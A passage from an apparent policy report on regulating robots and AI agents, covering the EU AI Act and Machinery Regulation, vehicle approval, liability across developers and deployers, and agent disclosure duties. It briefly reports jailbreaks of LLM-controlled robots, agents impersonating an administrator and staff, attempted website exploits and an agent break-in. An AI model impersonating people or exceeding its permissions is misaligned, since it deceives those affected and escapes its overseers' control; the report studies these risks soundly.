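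The change is less likely to affect the uses listed in Annex III, because the exclusion covers AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), and Annex III uses are high-risk under Article 6(2). Suppose the warehouse robot's software also measures how fast each worker restocks the shelves and assigns tasks accordingly. This is an employment use, so the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to it from December 2027. The operator would then have duties under Article 26 for the AI that measures the workers' speed, but not for the AI that prevents the robot's arm from hitting them.

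A single system might serve both a safety function and an employment use. For Section A products, the legislators specified which assessment procedure the provider of such a system should follow, but they included no such rule for Section B. The more sensible reading is that the AI Act still governs the employment use, because the legislators moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlapping safety rules, and the Machinery Regulation has no rules on treating workers fairly. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by keeping the two functions in separate systems.

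### What the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules for machines that learn, and these do not depend on the Commission's later additions. They cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must include hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its safety settings, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

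The limit on task and movement space resembles the limits IMDA recommends for an agent's action-space, but the limit for machines is legally binding. It is easy to apply to a robot that packs crates in marked aisles, but a manufacturer will find it much harder to define the task of a robot that takes spoken instructions and may be asked to do almost anything.

Further rules apply to machines that move around without a driver. Depending on the risk assessment, they must work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. They also need a remote supervisory function where relevant, and cannot operate if it is inactive. Other provisions require records of safety decisions and, where relevant, a way for the machine to communicate its planned actions to operators.

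Annex I of the Machinery Regulation determines whether an outside body must check any of this. Part A lists the products that always need assessment by a notified body. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, it has six categories, two of which involve machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers of Part B products, such as devices that detect people, can do their own assessment if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of products in neither part assess their own products.

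The meaning of "self-evolving" is not settled. Many machine-learning systems learn during development and then run with fixed parameters after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a system can still count as self-evolving if its behaviour results from what it learned. Intertek stands to gain customers from this reading, but there is a good argument for it. The regulation forbids hazardous changes to safety settings during learning, so few manufacturers are likely to sell a safety function that keeps learning in use. The two categories would be nearly empty if they covered only those products.

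The argument against the broader reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "evolving" and on the risk assessment rule, which refers to evolution during the machine's lifecycle. The narrower reading seems closer to the wording, but the broader one fits the regulation's purpose better. Until a court or the Commission clarifies the point, a cautious manufacturer would go to a notified body.

Official guidance may help, but it will not be binding. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that a guide to the regulation was still unfinished in April, with work on AI under way. By then the standards bodies had submitted 665 analyses of how far existing machinery standards meet the new requirements. Participants worried that many standards only partly cover the requirements on AI and cybersecurity.

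These gaps affect Part B in particular. The law in principle allows a manufacturer to assess the product itself, but it must use a notified body if no standard covers every relevant requirement. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. A manufacturer can add a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cybersecurity or both instead of having the whole machine assessed again.

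### Applying the rules to the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot is a machine, and because it shares its aisles with workers, it will need devices that detect them. The AI that detects people is a safety component because of its purpose. The AI that chooses how to grasp a box has no safety purpose, but it may still be a safety component if a mistake could swing the arm into someone. If a separate, conventional scanner reliably stops the arm whatever the grasping software does, a grasping error is much less likely to endanger anyone. Manufacturers therefore have a regulatory reason, as well as an engineering one, to pair a complicated model with a simple safety system.

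The need for outside assessment depends on how the manufacturer built and bought the AI that detects people:

- **It keeps learning in the warehouse.** Part A covers it, and a notified body must assess that system, though not the rest of the robot.
- **Its model is fixed, and a supplier sells it separately as a protective device.** Part B covers it. The supplier can do the assessment itself only if suitable harmonised standards exist, and the AI is high-risk in either case.
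- **Its model is fixed, and the robot's manufacturer built it in.** On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", Annex I may not list the robot at all. The manufacturer would then assess the robot itself, and the AI would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

A detector should arguably not get less scrutiny just because the robot's manufacturer made it in-house. The example also helps explain why relatively few machines are expected to meet the high-risk threshold at present. The UK government states this expectation in the memorandum that the Department for the Economy published. It bases its view on discussions with businesses and other stakeholders, and expects the number to grow.

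### The contrast with a surgical robot

Medical devices stayed in Section A. For example, a surgical robot's AI might stop the drill when it comes too close to a nerve. That AI is a safety component, and EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess all but the lowest-risk devices, so the AI is high-risk. The table compares it with AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine.

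| AI Act provision | Safety AI in a machine | Safety AI in a surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 (main requirements) | Commission must reflect it in machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Applies directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 17 and 19 (quality management, keeping logs) | Same | Same |
| Articles 72 and 73 (monitoring, incident reporting) | Same | Apply directly, though medical device law covers much of the incident reporting |
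| Article 26 (deployer duties) | Does not apply, and the Commission need not reflect it | Applies to the hospital |
| Article 50 (disclosure) | Does not apply to the safety AI | Applies if the system deals directly with people or generates content |

The surgical robot's manufacturer needs only one assessment, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device procedure. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can do this for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

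The legislators gave the Commission another way to reduce duplication for Section A products. By August 2027, it must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and limit the corresponding AI Act duties. It can do this for most duties of manufacturers and suppliers, but not for those in Article 26. The AI Act therefore still applies to the surgical robot by default, and the Commission has to justify each exception. For the warehouse robot, each requirement applies only once the Commission has written it.

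This contrast may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of medical device law that would move medical devices to Section B as well.

### How countries approve automated vehicles

Cars have been in Section B from the start, so vehicle law governs how automated cars are approved. The EU and many countries outside it use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before the manufacturer sells it. These jurisdictions base many of their requirements on UN regulations, and countries that apply the same regulation recognise each other's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

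| Regime | Who must agree first | What they examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A national approval authority | The manufacturer's safety management and safety case, with audits and tests | A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, for a final vote scheduled for June |
| Britain: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally with nobody monitoring it | Government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
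| US: federal rules | Nobody; the manufacturer certifies the vehicle | Vehicle safety standards, which do not assess driving software as a whole | In force; the federal regulator can order recalls |
| US: California | The motor vehicle department, and a second agency for paid rides | Test experience and where and when the vehicle can drive safely | In force |
| China: national pilot programme | The industry ministry, with other national and local authorities | Individual models, for use on specified roads | First two models with conditional automation approved in December 2025 |

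The UN draft adapts regulation to vehicles that operate in open surroundings. An earlier UN regulation, in force since 2021, covered one function, keeping a car in its lane on motorways, which an authority could test fairly thoroughly. No test track can reproduce everything a robotaxi may meet in a city, so the draft requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough, and to keep checking it against what happens on the road. On the usual timetable, a regulation adopted in June would take effect in early 2027.

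Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is easy for the public to understand but hard to measure, because the most serious crashes are rare and a new vehicle may need to drive a very long way before anyone can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

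The American system lets companies introduce vehicles quickly, but the federal regulator finds most software problems only after they appear on the road, so it relies heavily on crash reports. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from federal standards, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The states fill part of the gap in different ways. California has separate permits for testing and commercial use, while a 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially.

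China is approving self-driving vehicles in small steps. The two vehicle models approved in December 2025 can drive themselves only in limited conditions on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing, and a driver must be ready to take over. Cities including Shenzhen and Beijing have their own rules for trials and commercial services. Approving vehicles in small steps limits the harm that could result from any one approval, though a system that performs well on selected roads may do worse elsewhere.

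Robots have no equivalent of these regimes. No authority reviews a safety case for the warehouse robot before it enters service, even though it moves among people who did not choose to be near it, as a car does. A notified body may examine its safety AI, but in many cases the only assessment will be the manufacturer's own.

### Standards for industrial, service and humanoid robots

Robots often have no regulator to approve them, so technical standards are especially important. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation and surroundings. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work alongside people, including limits on contact force. The standard was not written to assess how a machine-learning model makes decisions.

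This standard only partly fits the warehouse robot, because the robot is an industrial arm on a moving base. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and an American series, R15.08, specifically covers industrial mobile robots, including those with arms. The manufacturer will probably have to combine several standards and examine for itself the risks that arise between them. For example, the arm may be safe when the base is still but reach a worker when the base turns.

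Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. It has covered personal care robots, such as those that carry people or help them walk, since 2014, and a revision is extending it to service robots more generally. Service robots often work around children, patients or visitors who have had no training, so manufacturers cannot rely on people to keep clear of them.

Cutting the power is usually a good way to make an industrial arm safe, but a humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall on someone if it loses power. Older standards largely do not deal with this problem. Experts are developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to adapt standards for other machines and justify their own solutions.

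A humanoid sold for the home might fall outside the Machinery Regulation. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment laws cover them, and a robot with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment. It is debatable whether a machine that can fold laundry, carry hot pans and lift a person is a household appliance. If it is, its manufacturer could assess its physical safety without an outside body, and its AI would probably not be high-risk under Article 6(1). A home robot could then face lighter rules than a factory robot, even though the people around it are less prepared.

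### Are the existing rules enough?

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for newer physical AI. They examined how rules in the EU, the UK and the US address physical, informational, economic and social risks. Their recommendations include mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability.

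The case that existing law leaves a gap is strongest for robots that can do many jobs. Vehicle law and industrial robot standards each cover a fairly well-defined activity, whereas a humanoid may work in a factory and a care home on the same day. Product safety law also barely addresses robots that film everyone they pass or replace a large part of a workforce. Data protection and employment law cover some of these effects, so the gap is smaller than it appears from machinery law alone.

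The rules are harder to apply to deliberate misuse. In experiments published in 2024, Robey and other researchers used manipulated instructions to make robots controlled by language models carry out harmful tasks. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, but it is less clear that this would cover an owner who deliberately uses a robot to hurt someone.

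The legislators thought that applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to the same machine might create overlaps, and that the machinery sector needed a simpler framework. Businesses consulted by the UK government had also said their main concern was the complexity of complying with several regimes. One set of tests and documents is cheaper than two, and engineers who understand crushing hazards may be better able than a general AI authority to decide how a robot arm should stop.

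This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that the problem may have been small. If few machines currently qualify as high-risk, few manufacturers would have faced two regimes, and the AI Act already allowed them to combine their documentation and risk management. According to the Department for the Economy, the Commission made no separate impact assessment of its proposal, and the UK memorandum adds that the proposal did not originally change the Machinery Regulation. The legislators therefore seem to have moved machinery without a full official estimate of the costs and benefits.

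The other weakness is that avoiding duplication cannot justify dropping Article 26, because the Machinery Regulation had no comparable duties for deployers. General workplace safety law overlaps with Article 26 to some extent, but the legislators could have moved the manufacturers' duties and still kept Article 26 for machines. Employers of people who work beside robots would then have had clear obligations.

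Trade unions make a broader objection. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the transfer leaves workers in limbo for two years, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

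They are right about standards, but the period of uncertainty is not unique to machinery, since medical devices have the same start date. From January 2027, the forklift's manufacturer may also have to enable recording of safety decisions if the AI counts as self-evolving, although the regulation reserves those records for the authorities. The greater danger for workers is that the Commission's requirements arrive late or are weaker than the AI Act's.

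Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and calls the July changes more cosmetic than real, because they mainly gave the EU more time. That is a fair description of the delays, but it fits the machinery transfer less well, because the transfer has already removed one set of duties and made the rest depend on legislation that the Commission has yet to adopt.

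## Deciding who answers for what the system does

Most duties in the EU AI Act attach to a role, such as provider or deployer, so a company has to know its role to know its duties. This is usually simple for a static model, such as a CV-scoring model that one vendor sells and one employer uses. It can be harder for an agent, because half a dozen companies may be involved in a single action.

Suppose the recruitment agent is looking for a warehouse manager and finds 2,000 profiles. It narrows the search to people who graduated in the last five years, which removes nearly everyone over 40. The recruiter had asked for someone "energetic, with up-to-date skills". The vendor's instructions told the agent to narrow any search that returned more than 500 people. The model treated a recent degree as a sign of current skills, and the networking site offered graduation year as a filter. An excluded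 candidate could reasonably complain of age discrimination, but nobody decided to exclude older people.

### The parties behind one search

The table shows where each party will stand under the AI Act once its high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and tested the model, but nothing about this vacancy | The model's general behaviour and the release of new versions | Documentation for companies that build on the model; risk management if the model has systemic risk |
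| System provider (the vendor) | The agent's instructions, tools and test results | Design, default permissions, updates | The full high-risk requirements |
| Tool supplier (the networking site) | How its search and ranking work | Which filters and results the agent gets | A written agreement with the vendor, if the vendor has integrated its service |
| Integrator (an IT consultancy) | How the agent connects to the employer's systems | Accounts, connections, settings | Nothing specific to this role |
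| Deployer (the employer) | The vacancy and the applicants | Whether to use the agent, for what, and with which permissions | Following the instructions, suitable input data, monitoring, competent overseers |
| User (the recruiter) | The request and the shortlist | The wording of the request and the final choice | Nothing personally, because the employer is the deployer |

An integrator, such as a consultancy that connects the agent to the applicant database, may control more of the agent's permissions than the vendor does. But it has no duties under the Act unless it supplies a component or becomes a provider itself.

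Tool suppliers can also be overlooked. When a vendor integrates another company's tool or service into a high-risk system, Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. But an agent can use a website without any integration. IMDA describes agents that operate a computer and browser by scrolling, clicking and typing as a person would. If the recruitment agent works this way through the employer's ordinary account, the networking site's operator may have no agreement with the vendor and may not know that an agent is searching the site.

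### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A staffing agency that offers the recruitment agent to its clients as "our AI recruiter" has put its name on the system. The agency and the vendor can still agree by contract to divide the work differently.

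Substantial modification is harder to recognise. It is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Suppose the employer connects the agent to candidates' social media accounts. Whether this makes the employer a provider depends partly on whether the vendor planned for it. The employer can check this in the instructions, where the vendor must list its planned changes. If the vendor plans for many kinds of tools, it has to show that the agent stays compliant with all of them, but if it plans for none, its customers risk becoming providers each time they connect something new.

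Responsibility is less clear when an agent extends itself, for example by writing a script that lets it read a new source of data. No person chose that change. The vendor is probably still responsible, because it built an agent with this ability and should have covered it in its assessment. However, the vendor might argue that the employer's request prompted the change.

An employer can also become a provider by building its own agent, which many platforms let staff do by typing instructions and ticking boxes. If a personnel department builds a recruitment agent this way and uses it under the employer's name, the employer is probably both provider and deployer. As a provider, it would need a conformity assessment, which few personnel departments would expect. An employer is much less likely to become a provider of the underlying model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company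 that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by retraining it, generally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which almost no employer would do.

When someone turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the July 2026 amendments clarified that this means providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

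A provider also needs such an exclusion to keep a general office agent out of the high-risk category. An employer that ignores it could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. That may be fair to an employer that broke the terms, but it is bad for the candidates, because the only company legally required to assess the system would be unable to do so properly.

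### Many hands and missing information

The graduation-year search is an example of the many-hands problem, since no single contribution seems serious enough to deserve the blame. Existing law covers most of the parties. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, attributes the difficulty to rules that assign duties to particular roles and sectors when the workflow runs through all of them.

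They argue that whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. With agents, different companies tend to hold these. The employer has the authority to stop the recruitment agent, but the vendor may hold the logs, and only the model's developer can change how the model interprets "up-to-date skills".

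The AI Act tries to close the gap by having the developer give documentation to the vendor, and the vendor give instructions to the employer. But the developer cannot foresee every tool and setting, so even accurate and complete documentation may not mention the problem the employer will have.

Model developers also need to hear about problems that deployers find. A deployer that sees a risk must tell the system's provider, but the Act does not clearly require the provider to tell the model's developer, who could sometimes fix the fault for everyone. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which a developer can do more reliably than hundreds of vendors building overlapping safeguards. Without such reports, if many recruitment products treat a recent degree as a sign of skill, each vendor might discover this separately, or not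 at all.

When agents work in chains, it is even harder to establish who is responsible. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, describes how errors can cascade from one agent to others and how consumers may not know which company to complain to. Organisations could map their systems in advance, and the regulators suggest that future "transparency agents" might monitor dealings between agents and keep an audit trail. Mapping is useful and fairly cheap. Someone would have to answer for a transparency agent too, so using one would add another supplier to the chain.

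### How other regimes assign responsibility

The UK regulators look first to the organisation that uses the agent. They write in the DRCF paper that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The paper is not a policy statement, but it describes laws that already bind companies. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers.

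The rule has a precedent of sorts in Canada, where a tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a chatbot's answer, but the reasoning would seem to apply at least as strongly to an agent that books the ticket.

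Personal agents complicate the rule because the user is a consumer, and there may be no deploying organisation apart from the company that sells the agent. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026), the competition and consumer regulator, stressed that ordinary consumer law applies. The seller must describe the product clearly, include all key information and offer fair terms. More of the responsibility therefore falls on the supplier from the start. The regulators had already written to ministers about what they expect of such firms (DRCF, 2026).

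In Singapore, IMDA asks organisations to allocate responsibility before they deploy an agent, both among their own staff and with outside vendors. The May 2026 version of its framework distinguishes companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a system or application. That distinction would help with the personnel department's home-made agent, where one company supplied the platform and another built the agent. In practice, though, the allocation depends on what each party will accept in a contract.

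The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with responsibility inside one company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that a developer must assign. Roughly, senior leaders supervise (risk oversight), named managers handle the risk (risk ownership), a separate function helps and monitors them (risk support and monitoring), and auditors test whether the arrangement works (risk assurance). The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These assignments should help a regulator find the manager who approved a risky release. They are of little use to an employer, because the commitments cover only models with systemic risk and give no responsibilities to companies further down the chain.

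British vehicle law goes furthest in naming one responsible party. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised to drive itself only if it has an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must ensure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally after sale. The authorities can fine the entity, order it to fix problems or suspend the authorisation. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but can still be prosecuted over matters such as insurance. They must also take over when the vehicle properly requests it. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator also has duties.

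Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. If an insured vehicle injures someone while driving itself, that person claims from the vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or an update caused the crash.

This arrangement would be difficult to copy for software agents. An authorised self-driving entity can answer for the whole car because the owner cannot easily give the car new abilities, whereas customers often add tools to agents. The warehouse robot is a better candidate because its manufacturer controls most of the finished machine.

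### Paying for harm: the new product liability rules

Having a duty under the AI Act is different from having to compensate someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. Under both, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. As Jenkins and colleagues note, the revised directive clarifies that software, including AI, can count as a product. This includes software that customers use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

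The directive also makes a case easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the product's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. This presumption could be especially important for AI, because even the manufacturer may be unable to say exactly why a model acted as it did.

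Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A candidate who lost the chance of a job because of the graduation-year filter would get nothing under it and would have to sue the employer for discrimination. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law requires the employer to prove that there was none. An employer that cannot reconstruct its agent's search would struggle to do so.

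If she wins, the employer can try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the model's developer. But the vendor's and developer's standard terms are likely to limit what they owe, so the employer may bear the loss even when the fault lay in the model.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some claims like hers. It covered harm caused by someone's fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that the fault led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

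Several members of the European Parliament have since pointed to gaps in the law after incidents involving AI agents, according to Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, who was interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, repeatedly maintained in October that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may prove enough to prevent harm, but it leaves open the question of compensation, because fines under the Act do not go to victims.

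Model developers are the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers. The directive leaves some room for such gaps. A developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, but a claimant would need to establish how safe people are entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be. The developer can also argue that the vendor's design caused the defect. If an agent does damage during internal testing, before the developer has released anything, there may be no product on the market for the directive to cover.

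### A robot, an update and an injured worker

Product liability works best for physical injury. Suppose an operator buys the warehouse robot in 2027. A year later, the AI company that supplies the robot's model sends out an update to make picking faster, and the manufacturer has authorised such updates. The next morning, the robot reaches for a low shelf, swings its arm wider than before and breaks a worker's wrist.

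The manufacturer is the obvious defendant. It normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within its control. That includes updates it authorises another company to supply, so it has to compensate the worker even if it never saw the new version of the model.

The AI company is also liable if its update made the robot defective. It could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the robot's design or from the manufacturer's instructions, such as an order to remove a limit on the arm's speed. If both companies are liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

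The integrator can be liable as a manufacturer if it fitted a longer gripper without the manufacturer's approval and this was a substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation similarly gives the manufacturer's duties to whoever substantially modifies a machine. Article 25 of the AI Act does not apply to the robot's high-risk safety AI, which now comes under machinery law. If the integrator only installed the robot badly, the worker would generally have to prove fault under national law.

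The warehouse operator did not make the robot, so product liability does not normally apply to it. But it might have broken its duties as an employer under workplace safety law by letting staff into the aisle before anyone had checked the update. In many countries, an injured worker claims first from a public or compulsory accident insurance scheme, and may be unable to sue the employer unless the employer's conduct was particularly serious. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer owes the worker the same amount even if the operator was partly to blame.

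The worker needs to know what the update changed and how the arm moved before and after it, so the robot's logs are important evidence. A court can order a defendant to disclose only what it has. The manufacturer may have the movement records but not the AI company's test results, which is a good reason to sue both. If the evidence still does not explain the swing, the worker could argue from the timing of the accident that a defect was likely.

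The date of sale could change the outcome. If the operator had bought the same robot in 2025, the 1985 directive would probably apply, and the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The worker might answer that the update changed the robot so substantially that it became a new product in 2028. For several years, warehouses may contain identical robots that run the same software but fall under different liability rules.

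### Deployers or developers

The argument for holding deployers fully responsible begins with their control over the agent. The employer chose to use it, gave it permissions and benefits from its work. The employer is also the company a candidate can identify. If it has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it has good reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow and to avoid vendors that cannot explain their products. This approach needs little new law, and Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts traditional liability less than people tend to assume.

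Those who want more responsibility upstream reply that a deployer cannot inspect or repair a model. A small business that rents an agent cannot prevent the model from reading "up-to-date skills" as "young". Gardhouse and colleagues point to software providers in the United States that pushed risk management onto end users, who often had no practical control over the risk. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, makes the more radical proposal that whoever runs a model should be liable for its actions without proof of fault, and sometimes criminally liable. This would often be the developer, since many agents call a model on its developer's servers, but a company that ran an open model itself would be liable instead.

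California's AB 316, in force since January, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The statute does not specify how these parties should share the cost, and each can still argue that another was more at fault.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that current US law covers agents that go out of control. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) likewise argues that liability could work only if the law changes. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*,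 2026). Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, for which few settled standards of care exist. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, over a break-in by its agents, may help develop those standards.

Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects more liability to discourage the most advanced developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, presumably because their findings could help a future plaintiff. He concludes that liability after the event is not enough and that governments or neutral experts must check developers' work in advance.

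On balance, it makes sense for the deployer to answer to the people affected and then recover the cost from whichever company could have prevented the harm. A candidate should not have to trace a search through four companies before she can complain. Recovery is the weak part of this arrangement. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape an injured person's claim, but a deployer that has paid compensation for discrimination or financial loss has no comparable protection against its vendor's terms. Legislators could give deployers a claim against vendors that standard terms cannot remove, limited to faults the deployer could not see or correct and to uses the vendor had approved. Vendors would probably raise prices and approve fewer uses. For now, an employer has to negotiate for this protection, and small employers will often have to accept the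 vendor's terms or do without the agent.

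## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI agent or robot

A candidate can complain to an employer about its agent only if she knows that an agent contacted her and whom it was acting for. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, even to systems that were already on the market. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so the recruitment agent's vendor must already comply. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

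The article does not mention agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it applies to agents, but are not binding. The Commission's cover note of 20 July, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

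### When an agent must identify itself

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that are meant for two-way exchanges with people and communicate with them directly. The system can start the exchange, so an unsolicited email counts. A recruiter who drafts a message to a candidate with an AI tool and then sends it personally is outside the rule. But a vendor cannot avoid the duty just because a recruiter could have checked its agent's messages. The agent falls outside the rule only if someone reviews each message and sends it as the candidate's main contact.

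The European Commission says providers must design AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, as well as that they are artificial. This also applies when several agents work together. For example, if an employer's agent asks a scheduling company's agent to phone a candidate, the candidate should learn that the caller is an AI system acting for the employer.

Providers often can't predict who their agents will interact with. When they can't, they must build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The May draft required this where contact was "reasonably foreseeable", according to Conventus Law, which called it a meaningful expansion from disclosing where contact is certain to disclosing where it is plausible. The final wording seems slightly narrower than the draft's.

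The duty to name the person behind an agent has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that the agent is an AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies the duty to name the person by saying that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable. That is a sensible policy, but a provider whose agent disclosed only that it was an AI would have a reasonable defence in court.

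Telling the model to identify itself may not be enough. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that edited an old wiki under an administrator's username with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents impersonated staff in October 2026, during another organisation's evaluation. These incidents are a good reason to put the notice in the software around the model, although they did not involve ordinary recruitment products. For example, the recruitment agent's email tool could add a label to every message just before sending it, so that the model cannot leave the label out. This is harder when an agent types into another company's website, because the vendor does not control the form.

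### A first message from the recruitment agent

The following email would meet the duty:

> **Subject: AI message from Example Logistics about a warehouse manager job**
>
> This message comes from an AI recruitment agent, not a person. It is acting for Example Logistics, which is hiring a warehouse manager in Ghent, and it found your profile on a professional networking site. If you reply, the agent will read your answer and use it to rank you against other candidates. Our recruiter, Jan Peeters, will then decide whom to interview. You can contact Jan directly using the details below, or reply "stop" to stop receiving messages.

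The first two sentences meet the guidelines. The sentence about ranking is for a separate duty. From December 2027, employers that use high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they do, and the European Commission accepts a single notice for both purposes. The employer would also have to meet the information requirements of data protection law.

A message signed "Emma, your recruitment assistant" would not meet the disclosure requirement, because "assistant" is too vague. A notice would also be inadequate if it appeared only in the terms and conditions or mentioned only the technology ("this system uses LLMs"). One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the vendor must also design the agent to answer truthfully if a job candidate later asks whether she is writing to a person.

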